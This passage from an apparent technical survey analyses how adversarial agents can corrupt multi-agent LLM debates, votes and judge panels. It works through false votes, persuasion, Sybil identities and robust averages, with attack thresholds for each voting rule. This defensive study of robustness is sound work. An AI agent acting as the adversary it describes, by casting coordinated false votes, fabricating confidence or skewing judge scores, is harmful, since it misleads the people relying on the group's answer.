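The sum runs over the agent's neighbours, α is the strength of their pull, and β_i is the strength of the anchor's pull. If the anchor equals the agent's first belief, the formula becomes a version of the Friedkin-Johnsen model. An anchor outside the range of starting beliefs can pull the agent's belief out of that range.

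The team ran ten cases three times with each of three models. They fitted the formulas to some runs and used them to predict how beliefs changed in another run of the same case.

| Model | Runs that left the range by more than 0.10 | R² on new runs, Friedkin-Johnsen | R² on new runs, hidden anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 77% | 0.04 | 0.44 |
| Qwen3-32B | 23% | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 27% | 0.12 | −0.94 |

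The hidden anchor clearly improved predictions only for Llama. For gpt-oss-20b, the predictions were less accurate than guessing the average change every time. The Friedkin-Johnsen scores are far below those of Abedini and colleagues. The models, tasks and networks differed, and so did the tests. Predicting how much a belief will change is harder than predicting a belief that has nearly settled.

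Some escapes could be noise. If three agents start with almost the same belief, a small random change is enough to move a belief out of the range. With a margin of 0.02, beliefs left the range in about 75% of runs for all three models. A control without neighbours would show how often beliefs leave the range anyway.

An agent can also have a good reason to become more confident than any of its peers. If two agents start from even odds and each reach 0.7 from independent evidence, the combined evidence supports about 0.84, while averaging their beliefs would give only 0.7. Independent evidence doesn't explain this experiment well, though, because all the agents saw the same symptoms. Llama's beliefs moved the most, but its groups reached the correct diagnosis in only 43% of runs, compared with 57% for each of the other models.

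Pokharel and Dantu infer the anchor from the agents' answers and do not claim to have found it inside the model. It probably isn't a lasting private memory. *BOUNDARY_SYNC* (2026) suggests that agents' influence on one another depends only on the text currently in their prompts. An agent may stay near its first answer because the prompt repeats that answer, or because the model tends to give the same answer whenever it is given the question.

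If such anchors exist, an agent could recover the right answer after an attack, or drift to a wrong one with no adversary present. Anyone fitting an averaging model therefore also needs a run without an adversary for comparison.

### When debate leaves the average belief unchanged

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, ask whether discussion among honest agents should be expected to help at all. Their model makes these assumptions:

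- Each agent has a positive score for every option, and it gives an option with probability equal to that option's share of its total score.
- After each round, the agent adds one point to an option for every agent it can see, including itself, that gave that option.
- An answer counts for one point whether it is right or wrong, and however good the reasoning behind it.
- An agent's belief in the correct answer equals the average belief of the agents it can see. This is true if identical agents all see one another.

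Under these assumptions, belief in the correct answer is a martingale, meaning that its expected value after a round equals its value before the round.

For example, suppose five identical agents each start with 6 points for the right answer and 4 for a wrong one, so each has a belief of 0.6 in the right answer. On average, three of the five answer correctly, so the expected new belief is (6 + 3) / (10 + 5), which is still 0.6. In a single debate, the belief can rise to 0.73 if all five answer correctly or fall to 0.47 if only one does.

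A majority vote can become less accurate even when the average belief stays the same. In this example, a vote on the first answers is right 68.3% of the time. After one round of debate, it is right 67.5% of the time, because all five agents have updated on the same lucky or unlucky set of answers and their errors are no longer independent.

### Voting compared with debate

Choi and colleagues compared a simple vote on agents' first answers with nine forms of debate, using five agents and seven tests. With Qwen2.5-7B, single agents averaged 72.1%, the best form of debate 73.8% and voting 76.9%. With Llama-3.1-8B, the averages were 62.0%, 69.9% and 72.4%, in the same order. Debate beat voting on some tests, including professional medicine for Qwen. On the four tests with three GPT-4 agents, voting and debate scored within two percentage points of each other.

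The team also reports that agents' average accuracy stayed roughly flat from round to round, as the theory predicts. But the published figures start at round 1. Qwen's arithmetic accuracy in that round was 54.0%, compared with 81.4% for single agents. If round 1 is the first round of debate, accuracy had already fallen sharply before the flat stretch began, which the theory does not predict. On formal logic, Qwen's accuracy fell from 49.4% in round 1 to 40.5% in round 5.

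Another test used the answer key to stop agents from abandoning a correct answer. After five rounds, Qwen's average rose from 70.8% to 82.9%, well above the result from voting. Real systems have no answer key, but the test shows how much debate could improve accuracy if agents corrected errors without abandoning correct answers.

### How an adversary or private critique breaks the balance

An adversary violates the fourth assumption because it never gives the right answer and so lowers the average that honest agents see. If it replaces one of the five agents in the example, the expected number of right answers falls from 3 to 2.4. The honest agents' expected belief drops to (6 + 2.4) / 15, or 0.56, after one round, to 0.53 after two and to just under one half after four. Each drop is smaller than the last because five more answers matter less as the agents accumulate points. Other experiments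 have likewise found that most of the damage comes early.

Useful reasoning shifts belief toward the right answer instead. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Self-Debate*, add a private critique to the model, in which an agent judges the arguments for itself and awards extra points. If it gives 4 of 5 extra points to the right answer, the honest group's expected belief in that answer rises from 0.6 to (6 + 3 + 4) / 20, or 0.65. In general, a critique helps if the share of points it gives to the right answer exceeds the agent's current belief in that answer.

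With the adversary present, that is no longer enough, because the critique has to give 72% of its points to the right answer to keep the belief at 0.6 in the first round. An agent could therefore judge arguments well enough to benefit from an honest debate but still become less confident in the right answer when an adversary takes part.

Liu, Chen and colleagues also find that the guaranteed gain grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds, even if the critique stays just as good. Meanwhile, agents read increasingly similar material and make more of the same errors, which weakens the final vote. This could explain why debates often help at first and then stop helping.

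Some newer models seem to depart from the neutral case. *When Debate Helps* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found no gain from debate with Qwen2.5-3B. With Qwen3-4B, however, debate averaged 74.8% on eight tests, compared with 71.6% for a vote over 20 answers. Most of that difference came from one test of 60 questions on moral judgment, where accuracy rose from 30% to 50%. The average gain on the other seven tests was 0.8 points.

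Zhao and colleagues divide the gain from debate into three parts. They add the right answers that debate recovers from a minority of agents to the right answers that no agent had at first, then subtract the right answers that the vote had produced but the debate lost. An adversary can increase these losses even if the debate still recovers some minority answers.

Other explanations of why debate helps also depend on honest participants. Hu, Tan and colleagues argue in *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection* (2025) that discussion can beat a majority vote. In *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026), Yoa, Sim and colleagues reconcile this with the neutral result by pointing to different assumptions. In Hu and colleagues' theory, at least one agent starts with an answer that strongly fits the truth, and the others treat it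 as evidence. But agents that update on strong-looking evidence could also be persuaded by a well-made fabrication. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) shows that expected belief in the right answer rises if agents give more weight to confident peers and more confident agents are more likely to be correct. An adversary can claim to be certain, and the same weighting then increases its influence.

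## How many false votes each voting rule can absorb

An adversary can also win without persuading anyone. If every honest agent keeps its answer whatever the adversaries write, only false votes can do damage. In that case, the number of false votes a group can absorb depends on the right answer's lead among the honest agents and on the aggregation rule.

### The margin between two answers

With two possible answers, let R be the number of honest votes for the right one, W the number of honest votes for the wrong one, and F the number of false votes. In a head count, the right answer wins when

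R > W + F

In other words, the honest margin R − W has to be larger than F. If each of H honest agents is right with probability p, the expected margin is

Hp − H(1 − p) = H(2p − 1)

With 100 honest agents and an accuracy p of 0.7, the average split is 70 to 30 and the expected margin is 40. Adversaries need 41 votes to overturn that split, which would make them 29% of all voters. In general, the expected margin is larger than the number of false votes as long as adversaries make up less than (2p − 1) / 2p of all voters. That limit is one half if honest agents are always right and one sixth if p is 0.6.

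The margin varies from question to question. If the honest agents err independently, its standard deviation is 2√(Hp(1 − p)), or 9.2 votes here, so about 95% of questions have a margin between 22 and 58. The table gives the chance that the wrong answer wins for each number of false votes. These numbers are all odd, so there are no ties.

| False votes against 100 honest agents | Chance that the wrong answer wins |
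|---|---|
| 11 | 0.1% |
| 21 | 2.1% |
| 31 | 16% |
| 41 | 54% |

Small groups are more fragile because, as the number of agents falls, the standard deviation of the vote margin shrinks more slowly than the expected margin. Ten honest agents with the same accuracy have an expected margin of 4 votes and a standard deviation of 2.9. Adding three false votes makes the wrong answer win 35% of the time, about twice as often as adding 31 false votes to a group of 100 honest agents. Correlated errors among honest agents increase the standard deviation further.

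### False votes for several answers

In voting theory, plurality is the rule that the most common answer wins. When a question has more than two possible answers, the winner can have less than half the votes. Papers on language models usually call this rule majority voting, as *The Consensus Trap* (2026) points out.

Suppose 70 of 100 honest agents are right and the other 30 are split equally among three wrong answers. Adversaries that all back one of the wrong answers need 61 votes to win by 71 to 70. If they spread their votes evenly over all three, they need 183, because no wrong answer can win until it gets 61 false votes.

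The honest agents' mistakes matter in the same way. If all 30 mistaken agents give the same wrong answer, 41 false votes for it are enough. An adversary therefore usually does best by voting for the most common wrong answer. Coordination also helped the adversaries in *MADBench*, where a model, rather than a head count, decided the outcome.

### What false votes can force and what they can only block

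An attacker may want a particular wrong answer to win, or may only want to stop the right one. These goals take almost the same number of votes under plurality, but not under every rule. Three others show the difference:

- **Borda count:** each voter ranks the answers. With three answers, a first place earns 2 points, a second place 1 and a last place 0, and the highest total wins.
- **Condorcet rule:** an answer wins only if more than half the voters prefer it to each of the others, taken one at a time. Otherwise the group gives no answer.
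- **Supermajority:** an answer wins only if its share of first choices passes a threshold, here 55%. Otherwise the group gives no answer.

Suppose that 100 honest agents rank three answers, of which A is right:

| Ranking | Honest agents |
|---|---|
| A, C, B | 50 |
| A, B, C | 10 |
| B, A, C | 10 |
| C, B, A | 30 |

Without false votes, A wins under all four rules. The next table gives the smallest number of added ballots that would change this.

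| Rule | To stop A from winning outright | To make a wrong answer win |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 30 (a tie) | 31 |
| Borda count | 10 (a tie) | 11 |
| Condorcet rule | 20 | 41 |
| 55% supermajority | 10 | 56 |

The Borda count does badly because half of the honest agents rank C second. A starts with 130 points and C with 110, and each false ballot that puts C first and A last narrows A's lead by 2 points. Under this rule, a plausible wrong answer is a good choice for an attacker to promote, because many honest agents would rank it second.

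Under the Condorcet rule, 20 false ballots for B are enough to prevent any answer from winning, because honest agents prefer A to B by only 60 to 40 and the added ballots produce a tie. Making B win is harder because B also trails C by 80 to 20. C is the wrong answer that takes the fewest false ballots to elect, needing 41 to overcome A's lead of 70 to 30.

The supermajority is the hardest rule to exploit and among the easiest to block. Ten false votes reduce A's share to 60 out of 110, just under 55%, even if each names a different answer, so scattering votes no longer weakens the attack. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on what happens to unanswered questions. If a person can take them over, a missing answer may do little harm. But the rule makes it easier for an attacker to stop the system from working.

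### Setting the supermajority threshold

*Sybil-Resilient Reality-Aware Social Choice* (2019) derives the threshold from the share of false votes, σ. It covers votes on whether to change the status quo in groups that contain Sybils (fake or duplicate identities). When agents answer a question, "no answer" can serve as the status quo.

In the worst case, every false vote supports the same wrong answer. If half of the honest agents also support it, its share of all votes is

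σ + (1 − σ)/2 = ½ + σ/2

Any answer with more than ½ + σ/2 of the votes must have the support of most honest agents. The paper calls this property safety. It pairs safety with liveness, which means that the honest agents can still pass a decision if they all agree. They hold a share of 1 − σ, so liveness requires 1 − σ > ½ + σ/2, or σ < ⅓. If false voters hold one third or more of the votes, they can block every decision.

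Liveness is a modest guarantee because it assumes that honest agents can all vote the same way. Suppose 20 adversaries join the 100 honest agents, whose accuracy is 0.7. The adversaries are one sixth of the 120 voters, so the threshold is 70 votes and an answer needs at least 71.

| Rule | Right answer wins | Tie or no answer | Wrong answer wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 97.9% | 0.85% | 1.25% |
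| More than 70 of 120 votes | 46% | 54% | 0.001% |

The supermajority rule almost eliminates wrong answers, but it also eliminates more than half of the right ones. A designer would want it only if a wrong answer were much worse than no answer.

Honest agents that don't vote make the trade-off worse. Meir, Shapiro and colleagues (2020), in *Sybil-Resilient Social Choice with Partial Participation*, let μ be the share of all members that are honest but silent. Safety still has to hold if all of the silent members oppose the proposal, so its supporters must still exceed ½ + σ/2 of the whole membership. Only 1 − σ − μ of the members are honest and voting, so a rule can offer both guarantees only if

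3σ + 2μ < 1

Meir and colleagues prove that no other rule can do better. If one sixth of the members are false, both guarantees are possible only while fewer than a quarter of the members are honest and silent. The two groups that the paper gives as examples of meeting the condition fall just outside the limit, because the sum is exactly 1 in both. One has 20% false and 20% silent members, and the other has 10% false and 35% silent.

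If the silent members are a random sample of the honest ones, the condition relaxes to 3σ + μ < 1. The stricter condition is safer for debates, because agents that an adversary has pushed into answering "inconclusive" are unlikely to be a random sample. Most of them may have had the right answer.

### The majority barrier

*The Consensus Trap* proves a limit on every rule that uses only final answers and treats all agents and all answers alike. It considers groups in which the honest agents all give the right answer and the corrupted agents all give the same wrong one. A designer might want a rule to meet two requirements:

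- **Minority corruption:** if fewer than half of the agents are corrupted, the rule returns the right answer more than half the time.
- **Slight majority corruption:** if the corrupted agents only just outnumber the honest ones, the rule returns the right answer at least half the time.

The requirements use probabilities so that they also cover rules that involve chance. No rule of this kind can meet both.

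To see why, suppose the right answer is Lyon. Five of nine agents say Lyon, and four corrupted agents say Paris. To meet the requirement for minority corruption, the rule must return Lyon more than half the time. If the names are swapped, so that five agents say Paris and four say Lyon, a rule that treats all agents alike and all answers alike must return Paris more than half the time. But five corrupted agents could produce this same tally when Lyon is the right answer. The rule would then return the right answer less than half the time, which fails the requirement for slight majority corruption.

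Abstaining does not get around the barrier. A supermajority rule that needs six votes would return neither city, which avoids the wrong answer but fails both requirements. A designer has to drop one of the assumptions instead. The rule could give more weight to agents with a known record, prefer a default answer, or use information beyond the final answers. *The Consensus Trap* takes the last option by having agents take turns writing one shared line of reasoning.

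In one of the paper's experiments, five copies of a model answered separately, so none could persuade another, and their answers were counted as votes. Some copies received a private hint favouring one wrong answer. On a puzzle that involves tracking seven objects, Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy was 93.0% when two copies had the hint and 0.8% when three did.

Llama-4-Scout's accuracy fell only from 95.3% to 92.2%. Its copies often ignored the hint, and accuracy was still 78.1% when all five received it. The barrier applies to the number of false votes cast, which can be much lower than the number of compromised agents.

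### Adding voters and changing votes

Computational social choice, the study of voting rules with the methods of computer science, distinguishes attacks that change who votes from attacks that change existing votes. In 1992, Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick introduced the study of control, in which whoever runs an election adds or removes voters or candidates, or divides them into groups, but can't alter any voter's preferences. *How Hard Is Bribery in Elections?* (Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and Hemaspaandra, 2006) introduced the study of bribery, in which an attacker changes the preferences of up to k existing voters.

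Changing a right vote to a wrong one shifts the margin by two votes, while adding a wrong vote shifts it by one. If 100 honest agents split 70 to 30 for the right answer, an attacker therefore needs to add 41 votes or change 21 to make the wrong answer win. An attacker that takes over agents' seats at random needs about 29 seats rather than 21, because some of those agents would have voted wrongly anyway. The 71 remaining honest agents then favor the right answer by an expected 28.4 votes, slightly less than the attacker's 29.

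Much of this research studies how hard it is to work out a successful attack. *Anyone but Him* (Hemaspaandra, Hemaspaandra and Rothe, 2005) compares adding voters to make a candidate win with adding them to stop one from winning. Under plurality, an efficient algorithm can solve either problem. Under the Condorcet rule, blocking a win is still easy to compute, but forcing a win is NP-complete, meaning that no known algorithm solves every large case efficiently.

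That difficulty gives little protection against adversarial agents. It arises because the attacker has to choose helpful voters from a pool with fixed preferences, whereas an adversarial agent can submit any ballot. In the example with three answers, the agent has only six possible rankings to consider.

Bribery resembles persuasion in that both change the votes of existing members, and both work best on the members whose votes are easiest to change. Faliszewski and colleagues study a version in which each voter has a price and the attacker has a budget. In a debate, an agent that is already unsure corresponds to a voter with a low price. No reasonable voting rule is immune to bribery because, as Rothe observes in *Preference Aggregation by Voting*, an attacker that can change enough votes always succeeds. The same is true of an adversary that can persuade enough honest agents.

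But the bribery model leaves out much of what makes persuasion distinctive:

- **Certainty:** a bribed voter votes exactly as the attacker wants. Persuasion can fail, or it can leave an agent at "inconclusive", which has the same effect as removing a voter.
- **Belief:** a bribed voter may privately keep its old answer, and a private probe could reveal it. A persuaded agent gives the wrong answer in the probe too. An agent that knowingly sells its vote no longer tries to answer correctly, so its vote counts as vote corruption.
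- **Spread:** the briber pays for each vote, but a persuaded agent may go on to persuade others at no cost to the adversary.

A limit of k changed votes is a reasonable model of an attacker that takes over k agents, but a poor model of one that only talks to them.

### One attacker with many identities

A single attacker could cast all 41 false votes by taking part under many identities, which is called a Sybil attack. In *The Sybil Attack*, Douceur (2002) argues that large open networks can't prevent this without a trusted authority, except under unrealistic conditions.

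A network could make each newcomer solve a computational puzzle, but an attacker with 50 times the computing power of the weakest acceptable member can pass as 50 members. If the network tests newcomers at different times, even a weak attacker can create any number of identities by reusing the same computer. The network could instead admit anyone whom enough existing members vouch for, but a large enough group of false members can then vouch for any number of others.

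To close these gaps, all participants would need nearly equal resources, and the whole network would have to test every identity at the same moment. Each newcomer would also need more identities to vouch for it than there are faulty members in the entire system. Participants in a group of AI agents are unlikely to have nearly equal resources, because one operator may be able to run hundreds of copies of a model while another runs one.

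A trusted authority can issue one certificate to each participant. According to *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*, in practice, checking that nobody gets two certificates requires a manual or in-person process, which can be expensive and slow. The authority also has to detect and revoke lost or stolen identities. These requirements make an open group much less open. Separate certificates show only that two agents belong to different participants. Either agent could still lie, and two honest agents could run the same model and make the same mistakes.

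### Rules that make extra votes useless

A designer could look for a false-name-proof voting rule, under which casting extra votes brings no benefit, instead of checking identities. Researchers usually also want the rule to satisfy participation, meaning that no voter does better by staying away. *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation* (Bonifacio and Fioravanti, 2025) shows how much these two properties restrict the choice of rule, even if the attacker can only submit copies of its own ballot.

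If a voting rule satisfies both false-name-proofness and participation, adding a copy of an existing ballot can't change the result. False-name-proofness means the copy can't improve the result for the original voter, who may have cast it, and participation means it can't worsen the result for a new voter with the same preferences, who may have cast it instead. The ballots are identical in both cases, so the result must stay the same. By the same reasoning, 99 votes against 1 must give the same result as 1 against 1. The rule therefore ignores how many voters support each answer, which is the information that makes a group more reliable than one agent. A rule that doesn't use randomness can then decide between the two answers only by favouring one in advance.

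Rules that use chance can treat the answers alike, but they are hardly more useful. In *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules*, Conitzer identifies all the rules that treat answers alike and under which voting never leaves a voter worse off and no voter gains by casting extra votes. With some fixed probability, such a rule picks an answer at random. Otherwise it draws two answers at random and returns the one every voter prefers, or tosses a coin between them if the voters disagree. With two answers and honest votes split 70 to 30, the right answer wins half the time. The same is true if 100 honest voters all choose the right answer and one false vote is cast against it.

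These results assume that extra votes are free. Wagman and Conitzer (2008), in *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting*, find that the results change considerably when each extra vote has a cost. With two alternatives, the most responsive false-name-proof rule then picks the majority's choice with probability approaching 1 as the group grows. The protection depends on the cost being high enough relative to what an attacker gains from the outcome, so it suits routine decisions better than very high-stakes ones.

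The supermajority rule in *Sybil-Resilient Reality-Aware Social Choice* instead tolerates some false identities. It still counts votes, but it favours the status quo and can't guarantee progress once a third of the voters are false. It also needs an estimate of σ, which the paper suggests getting by examining a random sample of voters, for example through their Facebook profiles, and adding a margin for sampling error.

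With AI agents, such a check would have to distinguish adversaries from honest agents that are simply wrong, and underestimating the share of false votes weakens the guarantee. Suppose a designer sets the threshold for one sixth false votes, but 30 of 130 voters are adversaries. A wrong answer then needs 76 votes, so it can pass if the 30 adversaries and only 46 of the 100 honest agents vote for it.

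## Robust averages for scores and probabilities

In some groups, agents report numbers instead of choosing an answer. Several models may grade an essay from 0 to 10, or each agent may give the probability that a claim is true. The aggregation rule is then usually some kind of average, and an adversary can choose how far its report is from the truth.

### Four averages and their breakdown points

- **Mean:** the sum of the scores divided by their number.
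- **Median:** the middle score after sorting, or the point halfway between the two middle scores if their number is even.
- **Trimmed mean:** the mean of the scores that remain after dropping a fixed number from each end.
- **Geometric median:** an average for judges that each give several scores, such as one for accuracy and one for clarity. Each judge's scores define a point, and the geometric median is the location with the smallest total distance to all the points. With one score per judge, it is the ordinary median.

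Suppose seven honest judges give an essay 5, 6, 6, 7, 8, 8 and 9. The mean, the median and the trimmed mean that drops two scores from each end are all 7. Two adversarial judges then add false scores.

| False scores | Mean | Median | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 0 and 0 | 5.4 | 6 | 6.4 |
| −1,000 and −1,000 | −216.8 | 6 | 6.4 |

The last row assumes that the system doesn't check whether scores are on the scale. Making the false scores more extreme affects only the mean, because the other two averages depend on the false scores' rank, not their size.

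The breakdown point is the smallest share of corrupted inputs that can move an estimate arbitrarily far. With nine scores, it is 1/9 for the mean. It is 3/9 for this trimmed mean, which drops two scores from each end, because a third false score at the same end survives the trimming. It is 5/9 for the median, because the middle score stays within the honest range if no more than four scores are false. *ROPOLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026) gives the same value for the geometric median.

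An average can still be quite inaccurate below its breakdown point. For example, with four zeros among the nine scores, the median is the lowest honest score. If the system enforces a scale from 0 to 10, no average can move arbitrarily far, so a designer needs to know how far the chosen average moves in practice.

The choice of average can matter even without an adversary. *DLawBench* (2026), a test of legal consultation, uses the median of three model judges. If two judges find that a consultation meets a requirement and the third disagrees, the median is 1, as in a majority vote, while the mean is 0.67, a score that no judge gave. Across 168,383 sets of three scores, the median and mean differed most on the two measures that need the most professional judgment. Switching to the mean would have moved more than half of those scores by more than 0.05.

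### Huber's model and the median's worst case

The statistician Peter Huber proposed the standard model of such corruption in 1964. Each score comes from the honest distribution P with probability 1 − ε, and from an arbitrary source Q with probability ε:

score ~ (1 − ε)P + εQ

The analyst knows neither Q nor which scores came from it. If the honest scores average 7 and 20% of all scores are false zeros, the expected mean is 5.6. Adding judges reduces random error but doesn't change this 1.4-point bias.

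For the median, suppose the honest scores follow a normal distribution. The worst attack puts all the false scores on one side, say far above the honest ones. Half of all scores must lie below the median m, and all of those are honest, so (1 − ε)Φ(m) = ½. Here Φ(m) is the share of honest scores below m, with m measured in standard deviations from the honest average. Solving for m gives the formula in *Bias robustness of depth estimators in multivariate settings* (2025):

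m = Φ⁻¹(1 / (2(1 − ε)))

At 20% contamination, 62.5% of the honest scores lie below the median, which puts it about 0.32 standard deviations too high.

| Share of false scores | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 45% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest shift of the median, in standard deviations | 0.14 | 0.32 | 0.57 | 0.97 | 1.34 |

The shift in the median is measured in units of the honest judges' spread, so if honest judges disagree twice as much, the same share of false scores can move the median twice as far.

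Some error of this kind is unavoidable. According to *On the Optimality of the Median-of-Means Estimator under Adversarial Contamination* (2025), even the best estimator for normal data has a worst-case error that grows in proportion to the share of false data. If the analyst knows only that the uncorrupted data have a finite variance, the error grows with the square root of that share, so reducing false scores from 4% to 1% only halves the error.

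Huber's model adds false scores at random, but a real adversary may see the honest scores first. *Optimal Robust Estimation under Local and Global Corruptions* (2024) describes a stronger attacker, who can replace any of the scores, up to a share ε, after they have all been collected. This attacker can therefore also remove the honest scores that most hinder the attack.

### When every honest score moves a little

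Now suppose the adversaries submit no scores but persuade all seven honest judges to lower theirs by 2 points. The scores become 3, 4, 4, 5, 6, 6 and 7, none of which looks unusual, and the mean, median and trimmed mean all fall from 7 to 5.

The same thing happens with any common shift c. For an average T of n scores,

T(x₁ + c, …, xₙ + c) = T(x₁, …, xₙ) + c

If all n judges' scores shift by the same amount c, the mean also shifts by c, because the sum changes by nc and is then divided by n. The median shifts by c because the order of the judges doesn't change, so the same judge stays in the middle. The trimmed mean and the geometric median also shift by exactly c.

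Statisticians call this property translation equivariance, and they usually want it. If every judge honestly finds one essay 2 points better than another, the group's score should be 2 points higher too. Acharya and colleagues cite a theorem that no average with this property can have a breakdown point above one half in large groups. The geometric median reaches that limit, but shifting every score by the same amount still moves it by that full amount.

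A rule without this property, such as one that pulls every result toward a default score, would reduce the harm from persuasion but also the effect of real differences in quality. As with a final vote count, the scores alone can't show which of the two has occurred.

The next table shows how far each average falls from 7 under false scores, persuasion or both.

| Attack | Mean | Median | Trimmed mean |
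|---|---|---|---|
| Two false zeros | 1.6 | 1 | 0.6 |
| All seven honest scores lowered by 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Both | 3.1 | 3 | 2.6 |

If the four-tally method measures damage in points instead of wrong answers, the robust averages reduce the vote effect but leave the belief effect at 2 points.

A small shift can reverse a close decision. Suppose five agents put the probability of a claim at 0.55, 0.60, 0.60, 0.65 and 0.70, and an adversary persuades each of them to lower it by 0.15. The median drops from 0.60 to 0.45 and the mean from 0.62 to 0.47, so a group that accepts claims above 0.5 now rejects this one.

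Selective persuasion can even shift the median more than the mean. If an adversary persuades the judges who gave 6, 6 and 7 to give 5 instead, the median falls by 2 points but the mean by only 0.6. But the median can stay the same when persuasion moves only a few agents a long way. If the two lowest honest scores, 5 and 6, fall to 0, the mean drops by 1.6 points and the median stays at 7.

### Measuring outliers and small shifts

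Zhu, Jiao and Steinhardt (2019), in *Generalized Resilience and Robust Statistics*, describe corruption by the distance between the original and the corrupted data. They use two distances:

- **Total variation** measures how much of the data has changed, however far it moved. Replacing two of nine scores changes at most 2/9 of the data, whether the new scores are 0 or −1,000.
- **Wasserstein distance** measures the smallest average movement that turns one set of data into the other. Lowering all seven honest scores by 2 gives a distance of 2.

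If the Wasserstein distance is at most ρ, the adversary can move the mean by at most ρ, which it does by moving every score by ρ in the same direction. Zhu and colleagues note that estimating the mean is trivial in this case because the ordinary mean already has this guarantee. No other estimator can do better than ρ in general, since a common shift could also be a real difference in the original data.

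Nietert, Goldfeld and Shafiee (2024), in *Robust Distribution Learning with Local and Global Adversarial Corruptions*, allow both kinds of corruption at once. The adversary changes a share ε of the data arbitrarily and moves the rest by an average of at most ρ. If the honest data have a variance of at most 1, the error of their estimate of the mean is at most about

√ε + ρ

up to a constant factor, plus a sampling error that shrinks as the data grow. No estimator can improve on these two terms by more than a constant factor. Reducing the share of false reports to zero would still leave ρ.

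A limit on outliers and a limit on small shifts correspond only imperfectly to vote corruption and belief contamination, because persuasion can move either a few agents or many agents far. In Huang and colleagues' groups, the three adversaries left about 60% of the honest agents with the false answer. That is too many agents for a limit on outliers and too large a change for a limit on small shifts.

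### Panels of model judges

Acharya and colleagues' system, RoPoLL, replaces the usual mean of a panel's scores with the geometric median. Thirteen models with 4 billion to 675 billion parameters scored responses from three datasets. In one, HelpSteer 2, human annotators had rated each response from 0 to 4 on five qualities, including correctness and coherence. The team formed panels of three judges, then randomly replaced individual judges' scores at rates of up to 50%.

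The benefit depended heavily on which false scores replaced the real ones. In one test on HelpSteer 2, the team set each quality at random to one end of the scale in 30% of judgments. A panel with 38 billion parameters in total had an error of 1.18 with the geometric median and about 1.45 with the mean. The largest single judge had an error of 1.55 under the same corruption, but comparing the two averages on the same panel is fairer because a single judge has no others to compensate for its false scores.

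The geometric median and the mean performed much more alike when the false scores were all zeros or mirror images of the true scores. Their errors differed by at most 0.3 in the panel the team examined most closely. Without added corruption, the geometric median's error was at most 6.4% higher than the mean's. The mean also did slightly better when the added errors were random noise centred on the true score.

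When 40% of judgments were replaced with wild numbers, most of them off the scale, the error on HelpSteer 2 was about 4,951 with the mean and 9.2 with the geometric median. Even 9.2 is larger than any error a panel could make with scores between 0 and 4. Corrupting at least two of the three judges is enough to break the geometric median, and at this rate that happens in about 35% of cases. Rejecting scores outside the scale before averaging would prevent most of this damage.

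The theory behind RoPoLL explains both its strength and its limits. If a share 1 − α of the judges' points lie within a distance r of some point z, the geometric median lies within C × r of z, where

C = (1 − α) / √(1 − 2α)

C is 1.03 when α is 0.2 and 1.34 when α is 0.4, and it grows without limit as α approaches one half. The point z can be anywhere. Acharya and colleagues take z to be the true score, because they assume that competent judges are right on average. If an adversary has moved the honest judges to a wrong score, the same guarantee keeps the geometric median near that score.

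The main theorem also assumes that judges err independently, although an extension allows equal correlations. Acharya and colleagues say their analysis does not directly cover judges that debate. Even without debate, the average correlation between two judges' scores was 0.49 to 0.71, depending on the dataset. Part of this correlation reflects real differences in quality between responses, which all competent judges should notice. The rest is shared error, which acts like a common shift not caused by an adversary.

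### Choosing an answer by its scores

Jo and Park (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, use the geometric median to choose among written answers. Worker agents answer a question separately, and evaluator agents then score every answer from 0 to 20 on five criteria, such as whether it contradicts known facts. The system combines the evaluators' scores for each answer and returns the answer with the highest result. It assumes that most workers and most evaluators are honest, and the evaluators do not confer before scoring.

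The system chose the correct answer to 71 of 100 MMLU-Pro questions, compared with 64 and 50 for two systems in which agents vote on a leader's proposal. Jo and Park simulated these two systems by assuming they would accept an answer about a third or halfway down the ranking. The comparison therefore shows the benefit of choosing the top-ranked answer more than that of a robust average.

A better test of robustness used one question and eight honest evaluators. Jo and Park added false evaluators that gave full marks to a false worker's answer and zero to all the others. The system still chose a right answer with six false evaluators but failed with seven, which is still a minority of 15. They did not test other averages, but their published scores are enough to work out how two of them would have performed.

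| Method | Most false evaluators it withstands |
|---|---|
| Mean | 5 |
| Geometric median | 6 |
| Ordinary median of each answer's total score | 7 |

With seven false evaluators, the ordinary median would give the two best right answers 66 points out of 100 and the false answer 39. The geometric median probably fails sooner because it works with all five criteria at once. The honest evaluators' scores differ in several directions and partly cancel out, while the seven false evaluators' scores all pull the median toward the same point. One question isn't enough to tell which method is better in general, but it shows that an attacker can change a ranking without reaching the breakdown point.

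This test covered only false scores. The false workers had inserted advertisements and altered numbers, and the honest evaluators easily recognized their answers as poor. But every evaluator reads every answer, so a more persuasive false answer could raise every honest evaluator's score. Jo and Park suggest that evaluators could debate to reduce the differences between their scores. That would limit how far false scores could shift the average, but it would also let a false evaluator influence the honest ones.

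### The outlier with the decisive evidence

Robust averages can also mislead when nobody is lying. Suppose eight of nine agents put the probability that a bridge is safe at 0.9. The ninth has read an inspection report that the others haven't seen, and says 0.05. The median is 0.9 and the mean is 0.81, so neither gives much weight to the one agent that knows about the problem. Brito and Baquero (2026) make this objection to robust aggregation in *When Latent Agents Lie*, pointing out that an honest specialist can be an outlier because of what it alone has seen.

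One of their tests, with no adversary, shows how much a group can depend on one member. They divided the evidence for 65 questions among specialist agents, and a coordinator combined the specialists' findings. When the specialists sent text, the coordinator answered 16 questions correctly, but leaving out one particular specialist made seven of those answers wrong. When the specialists sent their models' internal state instead, the coordinator answered 21 correctly, and 10 of those depended on one specialist in the same way. A rule that excluded these specialists would have made the answers wrong, though the specialists were not necessarily outliers.

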